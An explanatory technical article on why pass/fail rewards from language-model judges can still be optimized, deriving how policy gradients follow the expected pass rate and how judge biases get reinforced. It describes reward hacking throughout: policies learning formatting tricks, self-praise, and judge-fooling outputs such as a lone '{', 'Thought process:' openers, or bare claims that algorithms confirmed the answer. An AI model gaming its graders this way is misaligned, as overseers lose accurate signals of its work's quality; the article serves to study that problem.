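# Why pass/fail rewards can still be optimized through a policy's expected pass rate

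## What is a pass/fail reward, and why cut a judge's score at a threshold?

A pass/fail reward, or binary reward, is 1 for an output that a grader accepts and 0 for one that it rejects. It is used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned high rewards. For a sum or a computer program, the grader can be a simple check. No such check exists for an essay or medical advice, so developers often have a second language model, the judge, grade them. Judges make mistakes, and some of these are regular enough for the model being trained to learn them. One proposed defence is to keep only whether the judge's score reaches a threshold.

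Suppose a developer wants a model to explain vaccines to people with no medical training. The model being trained is called the policy. For the prompt "How do vaccines work?", the policy has a probability distribution over possible answers, and each request draws one of them, called a sampled output. A judge scores the output from 0 to 10. The developer sets a threshold of 7, so an answer that scores 7 or more earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. The pass rate is the probability that a sampled output passes. It equals the expected reward, because the average of a set of ones and zeros is the proportion of ones.

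The developer could also skip the cutoff and pay out the score directly. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026)

 describes a training run of that kind: a fixed judge model gave each output a grade from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the grade to lie between 0 and 1 and used it as the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, call a 0 to 10 quality rating from a language model common practice.

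Much of the research on these rewards uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces or discourages each according to its advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's average. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving its output distribution away from the starting model's, so a large change has to raise the reward enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty is optional, and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many training recipes for reasoning now omit it.

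### What a judge's score contains

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

True quality is the score the answer deserves. Noise is the random part of the judge's score, which would change if the judge graded the same answer again. Bias is the part that depends on some feature of the answer other than its quality, such as its length or layout. Noise averages out over many outputs, so a policy cannot learn to exploit it. A policy can learn to produce a feature that raises the score, because the bias recurs whenever the feature does. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case that causes trouble, in which the bias is easier to learn than the quality.

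Suppose the vaccine judge adds one point to any answer with headings and bullet points, and the policy produces four answers:

| Answer | True quality | Bias | Noise | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain prose | 5.0 | 0 | +0.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| B, with headings | 6.2 | +1.0 | −0.1 | 7.1 | 1 |
| C, plain prose | 7.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 0 |
| D, with headings | 8.0 | +1.0 | +0.1 | 9.1 | 1 |

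Answer B is a false positive, a bad output that the judge passes, and answer C is a false negative, a good output that the judge fails. The group's average reward is 0.5, so GRPO makes answers like B and D more likely and answers like A and C less likely, even though C is better than B.

The developer sees only the last two columns. Nobody can determine true quality from a judge's score, so researchers who study the problem keep a separate true reward, a trusted measure such as an answer key, which they use to check the policy but never to train it.

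The one-point bonus for headings is invented, but real judges show a similar bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting, where the right verdict was a tie. The share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Four of the five judges chose the formatted version in 73% to 97% of cases, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators who looked at 30 of the pairs, so easier reading may not fully explain the judges' preference. The effect of length varied more across judges. Llama 3.3-70B leaned towards longer answers (+0.44) and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly towards shorter ones (−0.12). All of these models are now old, and they were comparing two answers, not scoring one,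 so the figures are better evidence that such biases exist than of how large they are in any current judge.

Judges also tend to overrate their own writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether outputs met criteria that a program could also check. When an output failed a criterion, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if the output was its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports self-preference on medical questions in all eight judges it covers, though the size of the effect varied a good deal.

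This matters for training because the policy and the judge often come from the same family of models. Wang and colleagues, for instance, trained one Qwen model with another as the judge. If the judge gave every output in a group an extra point, the point would cancel out in GRPO's comparison as long as the reward was the raw score. With a cutoff, the extra point would effectively lower a pass mark of 7 to 6.

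Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward through the judge's errors rather than through better work. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which studies one possible remedy, gives a clear example. Its experiment trained a policy on school mathematics problems, using a score from 1 to 5 from a small language model judge as the reward. Although the judge had the correct answer, its scores rose sharply while the policy's accuracy on test problems peaked early, and the policy began adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags.

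Wang and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an output showed a chosen feature, then trained a policy on the total. In six of eight settings, the total kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The worst result came from a bonus for self-praise in training on medical conversations. The policy's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell from 42.8 to 36.1. Training with the same judge and no bonus raised it from 42.8 to 47.4.

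### The case for a cutoff

Pass/fail rewards came from tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, not from attempts to defend against biased judges. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that made this style of training popular, describes a rule-based grader that extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and tests whether it equals the known one. Such a task doesn't need intermediate scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that these rewards are appealing because they take little compute, need no human labels, and have a reputation for being hard to game.

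A judge with a pass mark may not deserve much of that reputation. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, while a language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Some judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. A policy can learn to produce such false positives on purpose, and each one earns the full reward of 1. A cutoff gives a judged task the same form of reward as mathematics, but it doesn't supply the answer key that made the mathematics checker accurate.

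Still, Chen and colleagues give a reason to use pass/fail rewards on softer tasks, in their case reducing a model's factual errors. Their reward is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the whole output and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They argue that this reward resists hacking because it gives no partial credit for changes of style, which can mislead a graded score. Their checker returns a yes or no directly, so there is no visible score to cut at a threshold, but the reasoning is the same as for the vaccine judge. An answer should not earn a little more by containing a little more of whatever the judge overrates.

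Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a different argument in *RLBFF*. They prefer yes/no questions to five-point scales because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. People find it easier to agree on whether an answer is concise than on how concise it is. This is a good reason to expect less noise but little reason to expect less bias, since graders can agree with one another and all be wrong in the same direction.

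Viswanathan and colleagues come closest to the running example, because they start from a graded score and cut it at a threshold. They observe that most prompts have many equally good answers, which a graded score ranks anyway. In their example, the prompt is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One widely used reward model (a model trained to score outputs) gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. A policy trained on those scores would learn to name Djokovic. That is harmless here, but the policy can learn to favor a style or length unrelated to correctness in the same way. A threshold between the good answers and the bad ones would give all the good ones the same reward.

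The same example shows that a pass/fail reward depends heavily on the judge. The model gave a score of −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing at that tournament, so any cutoff low enough to pass Farah also passes Sock.

The intuition behind the cutoff is that small amounts of bias should earn nothing, so a policy should have no reason to add headings. Plotted against the score, the raw-score reward is a ramp, and an extra point from headings adds a point of reward whatever the answer's score. The cutoff turns the ramp into a step, which is flat at 0 for scores below 7 and flat at 1 from 7 up. Adding headings to answer A raises its score from 5.3 to 6.3, which still earns 0. Removing them from answer D lowers its score from 9.1 to 8.1, which still earns 1.

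Answers B and C fit this description less well. B passes only because of its headings, and C would pass if it had them. The number of passing answers would rise from one if none of the four had headings to three if all of them did. Training works on the average reward over many sampled outputs, and that average can have a slope even where the pass/fail step is flat.

A cutoff may hide a judge's bias from the people watching the run without removing it from what the policy learns. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) gives a reason to worry about this. It treats every pass/fail verdict as an unreported score compared with one cutoff, and shows that the scores can stretch away from the cutoff or shrink towards it without changing any verdict. A 7.1 also earns the same reward as a 9.1, so a policy's outputs might settle just above the cutoff, with the judge's bias supplying the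 last few tenths of a point.

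## How can training improve a reward that only says pass or fail?

Training adjusts a policy's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the model that determine how likely each output is, in many small steps. At each step, the training method has to find small adjustments that would raise the reward. It can do this with a pass/fail reward because it needs only the slope of the pass rate, and the pass rate changes smoothly as the policy's probabilities change.

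The four vaccine answers are enough to show this. Suppose the policy is equally likely to produce any of the four, and adds headings to a random share *h* of its answers. Since only D passes without headings, and B, C and D all pass with them, the pass rate is

$$0.25(1-h) + 0.75h = 0.25 + 0.5h$$

Each answer gets a reward of 0 or 1, but the pass rate in this formula rises steadily with *h*, from 25% when no answers have headings to 75% when all do.

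### Differentiating the probabilities

The same thing happens in general. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives output $y$ to some fixed prompt, and let $R(y)$ be that output's reward. The pass rate is

$$p(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)$$

Outputs with a reward of 0 add nothing, so Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write the pass rate as the total probability of the accepted outputs.

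The gradient, written ∇, is the list of slopes of the pass rate with respect to each parameter. To find it, differentiate the sum term by term:

$$\nabla p(\theta) = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y)$$

The reward sits in front of the derivative as a plain number. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gives the reason in the proof of his main theorem: once the output is known, the parameters have no further influence on the reward. They affect the grade only by affecting which output comes out. (This assumes that the judge's own parameters stay fixed during training.)

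Nobody can list every possible explanation of vaccines, so nobody can compute this sum directly. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$ turns it into an average over outputs that the policy samples:

$$\nabla p(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Here $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make output $y$ more likely. To apply the formula, we sample some answers, grade them, and make each one that passed a little more likely. A single sample gives only a rough estimate of the gradient, but the estimate is correct on average. Williams called methods of this kind REINFORCE, and GRPO is a later variation.

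The headings example can be checked by hand. Suppose one parameter *w* controls the share of answers with headings through the S-shaped curve $h = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The derivative of the log-probability is $1-h$ for an answer with headings and $-h$ for a plain one. At *h* = 0.5, passing answers with headings make up 37.5% of samples and contribute +0.5 each. Passing plain answers make up 12.5% and contribute −0.5 each. The average over all samples is 0.125, which matches the derivative of the pass rate, $0.25 + 0.5h$, with respect to *w*.

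A flat reward does give training nothing to follow under a different method, which differentiates the reward itself. Robotics researchers can use this method when they train in a simulator whose physics they can differentiate. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares it with the sampling method on a step function with random noise added to its input. The expected value is a smooth curve with a positive slope. Differentiating the step gives zero at every sample, so the estimate is wrong however many samples the researcher takes, and because the samples all agree, the researcher can't detect the error from them. The sampling method gets the slope right on average, but its estimates are noisier. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because the method uses only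 the reward's value at each sample and ignores its shape nearby.

### Why a false positive counts in full

In practice, training methods usually subtract a baseline from the rewards. The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of that total is zero, and subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) makes this point for any baseline that depends only on the prompt. If the baseline is the pass rate, a pass has an advantage of $1-p$ and a fail has an advantage of $-p$, so training now also makes failed answers less likely. The gradient becomes

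$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar g_{\text{pass}} - \bar g_{\text{fail}}\big)$$

where $\bar g_{\text{pass}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{fail}}$ are the averages of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$ over passing and failing outputs. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives the version of this formula for a finite group of samples.

Because of the difference in brackets, each update moves the policy towards whatever is more common among passes than among fails. The gradient is a covariance between the reward and the direction that makes an output more likely, as *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) points out. The formula has no term for why an output passed, so a biased judge's preferences affect the policy too. If headings are more common among the passes, the policy will use more headings, whether they helped the reader or only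 raised the score.

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. Davis and Recht show that an idealized GRPO optimizes the arcsine of the square root of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself. The arcsine rises whenever the pass rate does, so for a single prompt, maximizing one maximizes the other, and the division only changes how much weight each prompt gets. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that another simplified GRPO, with a KL penalty, converges under mild assumptions to a pass rate above the starting model's. The proof's only assumption about the reward is that it is 0 or 1, so the result holds whether the reward comes from an answer key or from a judge that passes bad answers.

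The pass rate reaches its maximum of 1 when the policy produces only accepted outputs, in any mixture. A policy that gives only sound answers therefore earns the same full reward as one that gives only false positives.

### Which kinds of output become more common?

Suppose a policy starts out giving three types of answer to a hard medical question. Each type's acceptance rate is the share of its answers that the judge passes.

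| Type of answer | Share of outputs | Acceptance rate | Contribution to pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.10 | 95% | 0.095 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.85 | 2% | 0.017 |
| Wrong, with headings | 0.05 | 60% | 0.030 |

The pass rate is the sum of the last column, 0.142. A third of the passes are false positives, even though the judge rejects nearly all plain wrong answers.

To see what training does to the shares, consider one step that raises the pass rate but pays a cost for moving away from the current shares. Let $q_i$ be the share of type $i$ and $a_i$ its acceptance rate. The step chooses new shares $q'$ to maximize

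$$\sum_i q_i' a_i - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q' \,\|\, q)$$

where KL measures how far the new shares are from the old ones and $\eta$ is the step size. The solution multiplies each share by $e^{\eta a_i}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a small step, the multiplier is about $1 + \eta a_i$ and the rescaling divides by about $1 + \eta p$, which leaves

$$\text{change in } q_i \approx \eta\, q_i\,(a_i - p)$$

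Training makes a type of response more common when its acceptance rate is above the current overall pass rate, and less common when it is below. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for training with a 0/1 reward and notes that it is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a variant spreads if it is fitter than the population average.

At the start, the average is only 14.2%. Sound answers (95%) and wrong answers with headings (60%) are both above it, so both grow, and plain wrong answers shrink. Repeating the step many times gives the following path, where training time is the sum of the step sizes so far:

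| Training time | Sound | Wrong, plain | Wrong, with headings | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 85.0% | 5.0% | 14.2% |
| 1 | 21.2% | 71.3% | 7.5% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 38.9% | 51.5% | 9.7% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 58.9% | 30.8% | 10.3% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 15.5% | 9.3% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 91.5% | 2.9% | 5.6% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 94.4% |

The share of wrong answers with headings doubles before it declines. It starts to fall when the policy's average pass rate reaches 60%, the rate at which the judge accepts these answers. This happens once there are about 1.7 sound answers for every plain wrong one. From then on, sound answers push the average above 60%, so wrong answers with headings lose share even though the judge is biased in their favor. A developer who stopped training at time 3 would have a much better policy than at the start, but it would give twice as many wrong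 answers with headings.

The later decline in wrong answers with headings depends on the judge passing sound answers more often. If the judge passed 97% of these wrong answers, the overall pass rate could never rise above 97%, and they would keep becoming more common.

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model with the same structure, in which a policy first picks a reasoning pattern and each pattern has a fixed success rate $a_i$. They prove that the policy with the best trade-off between reward and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ gives each pattern its original share times $e^{a_i/\beta}$, rescaled so that the shares sum to 1. This is the formula behind the table, with training time equal to $1/\beta$, so a penalty weight of 0.25 would hold the policy at the row for time 4. They describe 0.001 as a typical value,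 and a penalty that weak lets the pattern with the highest success rate take nearly the whole share.

They also find that, in their model without a penalty, progress toward the best pattern can be very slow while the second-best pattern has a higher success rate than the policy's overall average. The medical example starts this way, with a 60% success rate for the second-best pattern and a 14.2% average for the policy.

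Their experiments fit the general picture. After training with a correct-or-incorrect reward on number puzzles, long sums and hard mathematics problems, the models shifted from less successful patterns to more successful ones. In the number puzzles, the trained model mostly stopped using one of the starting model's three main patterns and moved towards the most successful one. A language model sorted the answers into patterns for two of the three tasks, so those categories are somewhat imprecise. The rewards came from answer keys, so the experiments show that training favours patterns that are accepted more often, but not that it favours answers a judge wrongly accepts.

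The growth rule is a simplification in two ways. First, it is exact for the penalized step above, but Rad and colleagues show that plain GRPO behaves a little differently. If each type has its own adjustable parameter, common types move faster because the policy samples them more often. For example, with shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, the pass rate is 54.3%, and wrong answers with headings would lose share even though their acceptance rate is above average. At the starting shares, both the sound type and the type with headings grow in either version. Second, the table shows an average path. Real runs vary around it because they sample a limited number of outputs per prompt, and Williams warns that his theorem guarantees the average direction of a step but not where training ends up.

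### Can the policy learn which wrong answers pass?

The more important assumption is that acceptance rates stay fixed. Chen, Li and Zou found some support for this, since the success rate of a pattern sometimes barely changed during training. But they found this only sometimes, so the assumption could still fail when the judge is biased.

Suppose the judge is deterministic, so the same answer always gets the same verdict. A 60% acceptance rate then means that 60% of the wrong answers with headings always pass and the other 40% never do. If the policy can learn to tell these apart, each variant has its own acceptance rate, either 100% or 0%. The variants that always pass have an above-average acceptance rate until the policy's pass rate reaches 100%, and they all become more likely at the same pace.

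*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that, with a 0/1 reward and a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor. The accepted outputs therefore keep their original proportions, which are 0.095 to 0.017 to 0.030 in the medical example. As the penalty gets weaker, the pass rate approaches 100%, and the policy's answers approach 67% sound, 12% plain wrong and 21% wrong with headings.

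So the same starting point and judge can lead to almost no wrong answers or to one wrong answer in three, depending on how finely the policy can distinguish the answers that pass. A real policy presumably falls in between.

### When scores follow a bell curve

Sorting answers into types hides the score. To bring it back, suppose the judge's scores for a policy's outputs follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, which will be called the spread. With a cutoff at *t*, the pass rate is the part of the curve at or above *t*:

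$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m-t}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. For a cutoff of 7 and a spread of 1, the values are:

| Mean score | Pass rate | Gain from raising every score by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.6 points |
| 6 | 15.9% | 2.5 points |
| 7 | 50.0% | 4.0 points |
| 8 | 84.1% | 2.3 points |

The reward is a step function of the score, but the pass rate has a positive slope at every mean score. Even with a mean of 5 and a cutoff of 7, raising every score slightly lifts some outputs over the cutoff. The slope becomes very small when the mean is far from the cutoff, which limits how fast the policy can learn there.

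The mean score is the mean quality plus the mean bias. The formula depends only on this sum, so a point gained through bias raises the pass rate as much as a point gained through quality. A policy with a mean score of 6 could raise its pass rate from 15.9% to 50% either by writing explanations that are one point better or by adding headings to every answer to get the judge's one-point bonus.

The raw score has the same weakness, since a point from bias adds as much reward as a point from quality. The cutoff changes how much a point is worth at different places on the scale, but by the same factor for both. Whether the policy learns to explain better or to add headings therefore depends on which is easier to learn, and adding headings is easy.

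Training can find the bias from passes and fails alone because answers with more bias pass more often. Suppose the quality of the answers varies with a standard deviation of 0.8 and the bias varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1. At a mean score of 6, the 15.9% of answers that pass have on average 0.98 points more quality and 0.55 points more bias than the policy's typical answer. Training makes these answers more likely, which reinforces quality and bias in a ratio of 64 to 36. Rewarding the raw score would give the same ratio.

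The cutoff adds an incentive to increase the spread of scores when the mean is below the cutoff, because a larger spread puts more outputs above it. At a mean of 6, increasing the spread from 1 to 2 raises the pass rate from 15.9% to 30.9%. The effect reverses when the mean is above the cutoff. At a mean of 8, the same increase lowers the pass rate from 84.1% to 69.1%.

Williams describes how REINFORCE adjusts a bell curve when the learner can change both its mean and its spread, or standard deviation. When a sampled value earns a better-than-usual result, the spread widens if the value was more than one standard deviation from the mean and narrows if it was closer. With a mean of 6, a spread of 1 and a cutoff of 7, every pass is at least one standard deviation from the mean, so every pass widens the spread.

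This can make training favor a gamble on the judge's errors. For example, a style of writing might add two points to half of the policy's answers and take two points from the other half. The mean score doesn't change, so training on the raw score wouldn't favor the style. But with a mean of 6 and a cutoff of 7, the style raises the pass rate from 15.9% to 42.1%.

Because of the smoothing, a policy can also respond to a jump in the reward before its typical output reaches the jump. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) illustrates this with a policy that draws numbers from a narrow bell curve. The reward is the square of the number up to 1 and zero beyond it. The best mean for single samples is slightly below 1, because half the samples from a policy centred on 1 would earn nothing. With a pass mark, the reward is above the cutoff instead, so a policy gains by moving its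 mean above it, though how far real policies move is an empirical question.

### Random verdicts and random cutoffs

The policy provides some smoothing by sampling different outputs, and the judge can add more. A language model judge often samples its verdict, so the same answer may pass on one grading and fail on the next. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes such a judge, which generates either a 0 or a 1, and also defines a soft reward based on the probability that the judge gives to each verdict.

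If the judge passes answer $y$ with probability $a(y)$, the expected reward for that answer is $a(y)$, which can be anything between 0 and 1. The pass rate becomes

$$p(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,a(y)$$

and the derivation goes through as before, since Williams's theorem allows for random rewards. On average, training on the sampled verdicts has the same effect as paying out the probability of a yes. The individual rewards are still 0 or 1, but the policy is climbing a graded quantity.

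Random errors in the score do the same thing. Suppose the vaccine judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the judge grades each answer afresh. The probability of a pass for each of the four answers is then:

| Answer | True quality | Without headings | With headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | under 0.01% | 2.3% |
| B | 6.2 | 5.5% | 65.5% |
| C | 7.4 | 78.8% | 99.7% |
| D | 8.0 | 97.7% | over 99.9% |

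With fresh noise, headings raise the expected reward of all four answers, including A and D, whose verdicts they could not change before. The effect is small for A and D and very large for B, which is close to the cutoff. A policy still cannot exploit the noise, but the noise turns a small bias into a small increase in expected reward.

A developer might try to make the cutoff harder to exploit by changing it at random. Suppose the developer draws a new cutoff between 0 and 10 for every grading, with all values equally likely. An answer that scores 7 passes whenever the cutoff is 7 or lower, which happens 70% of the time. An answer that scores 8 passes 80% of the time. The expected reward is

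$$\Pr(\text{cutoff} \le \text{score}) = \frac{\text{score}}{10}$$

This is the raw score divided by ten. The random cutoff has undone the thresholding, leaving only extra variation in the individual rewards. Williams uses the same algebra to show that an artificial neuron with a noisy threshold is equivalent to one that switches on with a graded probability.

The expected reward rises more steeply when the cutoff varies over a narrower range. If the cutoff varies only between 6 and 8, the expected reward is 0 for scores up to 6, 1 for scores from 8, and rises in a straight line between them. The one-point bonus for headings then adds 0.5 to the expected reward of an answer whose score goes from 6.5 to 7.5, compared with 0.1 under the wider range.

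### What happens without any randomness?

If the policy always gives the same output to a prompt and the judge always gives that output the same verdict, the pass rate for the prompt is exactly 0 or 1. A tiny change in the parameters doesn't change the output, so it doesn't change the pass rate either. In the bell-curve formula, this happens as the spread shrinks to zero and the smooth curve turns back into a step. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) notes that if a policy has settled on one wrong answer, the gradient does not move it away from that answer.

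If a policy always gives the same answer, a random judge would not help it much. The verdicts would vary, but training would have no other answer to compare that one with, so the policy itself has to vary its outputs.

Language models normally vary their answers, since they choose each word by sampling from a range of possibilities. But training can only reinforce what the policy produces. Rad and colleagues show that a type of answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, however highly the judge would have rated it and whether it is sound or exploits a flaw. In practice, training will also rarely reinforce a type that appears once in a million outputs, because a group of eight or sixteen samples will almost never contain it.

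## When is there a signal to learn from, and which flaw is found first?

GRPO compares each output's reward with the others in its group, so a group in which every output gets the same reward provides no learning signal. If all eight answers to a prompt fail, or all eight pass, each reward equals the group average (0 or 1), and the difference between them is 0. GRPO divides this difference by the group's standard deviation, which is also 0, so the result is undefined. Standard implementations set the advantage to 0 in that case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains.

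Raw scores rarely tie in this way. Suppose eight answers about vaccines score between 4.1 and 6.6. Training on the raw scores would reinforce the answer that scored 6.6, which may have scored highest because of its headings. With a cutoff of 7, all eight answers fail, so training doesn't reinforce the headings, which is what the developer wanted, but it doesn't reinforce a clearer explanation either.

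How often this happens depends on the pass rate *p*. A reward *R* of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the mean of $R^2$ is also *p*, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mathbb{E}[R]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance is zero when the policy always fails or always passes, and it peaks at 0.25 when half the outputs pass. A group of *g* independent outputs is unanimous with probability $p^g + (1-p)^g$. For groups of eight:

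| Pass rate | Variance of the reward | Chance of a unanimous group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 92% |
| 5% | 0.048 | 66% |
| 14.2% (the medical example) | 0.122 | 29% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.090 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 92% |

Below a pass rate of 8.3%, more than half of all groups of eight attempts have the same reward for every attempt. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a run in which 85% of groups gave no gradient at the worst point, so the policy barely changed.

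A KL penalty still acts on a prompt when all the sampled attempts get the same reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this with 190 mathematics problems on which a small Qwen model had succeeded in all of 512 attempts or in none. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates. Some recipes skip such groups of attempts, as He, Fried and Welleck (2025) did in *Rewarding the Unlikely* when they trained a model to write formal proofs.

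Training on other prompts can still change a policy's behavior on a prompt with no signal of its own, because all prompts share the same parameters. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) models this spread in training runs on programming problems with a loophole in the grader. Its simulator estimates how strongly reinforcing an exploit on one problem raises the exploit's probability on the others. A policy could therefore learn to exploit a flaw on one prompt and then use the same exploit on a prompt where every honest attempt had failed.

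### How much is one pass worth?

Suppose one answer in a group of eight passes. The average reward is 0.125, so the passing answer is 0.875 above the average and each failing answer is 0.125 below it. The sample standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.875^2 + 7 \times 0.125^2}{7}} = 0.354$$

The passing answer's advantage is 0.875/0.354, or about 2.5, and each failing answer's is about −0.35. (Dividing by eight inside the root instead of seven would give 2.6 for the pass.) With *k* passes in the group, each pass has an advantage of $\sqrt{7(8-k)/(8k)}$:

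| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 3 | 1.21 | −0.72 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 5 | 0.72 | −1.21 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

A lone pass gets seven times the advantage of a pass in a group where only one answer failed.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of a group's update is scaled by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ for *k* passes in a group of *G*. This factor is largest when half the outputs pass and smaller when passes are rare. For groups of eight, it is 0.5 with four passes and 0.33 with one. But when only one output passes, it receives all of the group's positive reinforcement, so if it is a false positive, all of that reinforcement goes to the flaw.

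### Does GRPO always raise the pass rate?

The result of Mroueh that a simplified GRPO raises the pass rate comes from a formula for one round of training. Let $p_0$ be the starting pass rate, β the weight of the KL penalty, and ε a small constant that keeps the division by the standard deviation from failing. If the current pass rate is *p*, the next round of training produces a pass rate *p′* with

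$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

The exponential is always greater than 1, so the odds of a pass are above the starting odds after every round. If the pass rate settles, it must therefore settle above $p_0$. In the medical example, $p_0$ is 14.2%. With β = 1 and a negligible ε, the formula gives pass rates of 74%, 62%, 57% and 55% in the first four rounds. The pass rate then stays at about 55%, and it would settle higher with a weaker penalty.

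The proof assumes that the starting pass rate lies strictly between 0 and 1. It also leaves out clipping, GRPO's usual limit on how far one update can change an output's probability. Finally, it assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over outputs and reach the exact optimum in each round, although Mroueh shows that small errors shift the final pass rate only slightly. Convergence is guaranteed only when the penalty is strong enough and the starting point is close enough to the final one. For β = 5 and a starting pass rate of 0.1%, Mroueh's iteration did not settle.

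Mroueh also trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, rewarding correct answers. Its success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. On questions where its success rate started at zero, the rate barely rose.

The proof holds for any 0/1 reward, so GRPO also amplifies a flawed judge's false positives, as Gupta and Joshi point out. If the judge's verdicts are fixed, Mroueh's ideal policy keeps the accepted outputs in their original proportions relative to one another. In the medical example, wrong answers that the judge accepts then grow from 4.7% to about 18% of all outputs as the pass rate rises from 14.2% to 55%.

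That ideal policy raises the probability of every false positive by the same factor, so we can't use the theorem to predict which flaw a real policy will learn. A real policy is trained only on the few outputs it samples, and some flaws appear in those samples much more often than others.

### Which flaw does a policy find first?

Some judges that compare an answer with a reference solution will accept a lone "{", or just the words "Thought process:", as correct. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested judges on many such patterns, and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) added openers like "Thought process:". These tests show which patterns a judge accepts but not how often a policy would write them, and training can only reward patterns that the policy produces.

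*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines a pattern's exposure as the starting policy's rate of producing it multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate on it. The exposures below are also multiplied by the number of outputs per training step, 256 in the paper's runs, so they give the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

For example, in one of their runs, the policy first exploited bare claims that advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer, although the judge was easier to fool with empty explanations of why the answer was correct. The policy produced the claims in 2.13% of its outputs and the judge accepted 61% of them, for an exposure of 3.3. It produced the explanations in 0.59% of outputs and the judge accepted 90% of them, but their exposure was only about 1.4.

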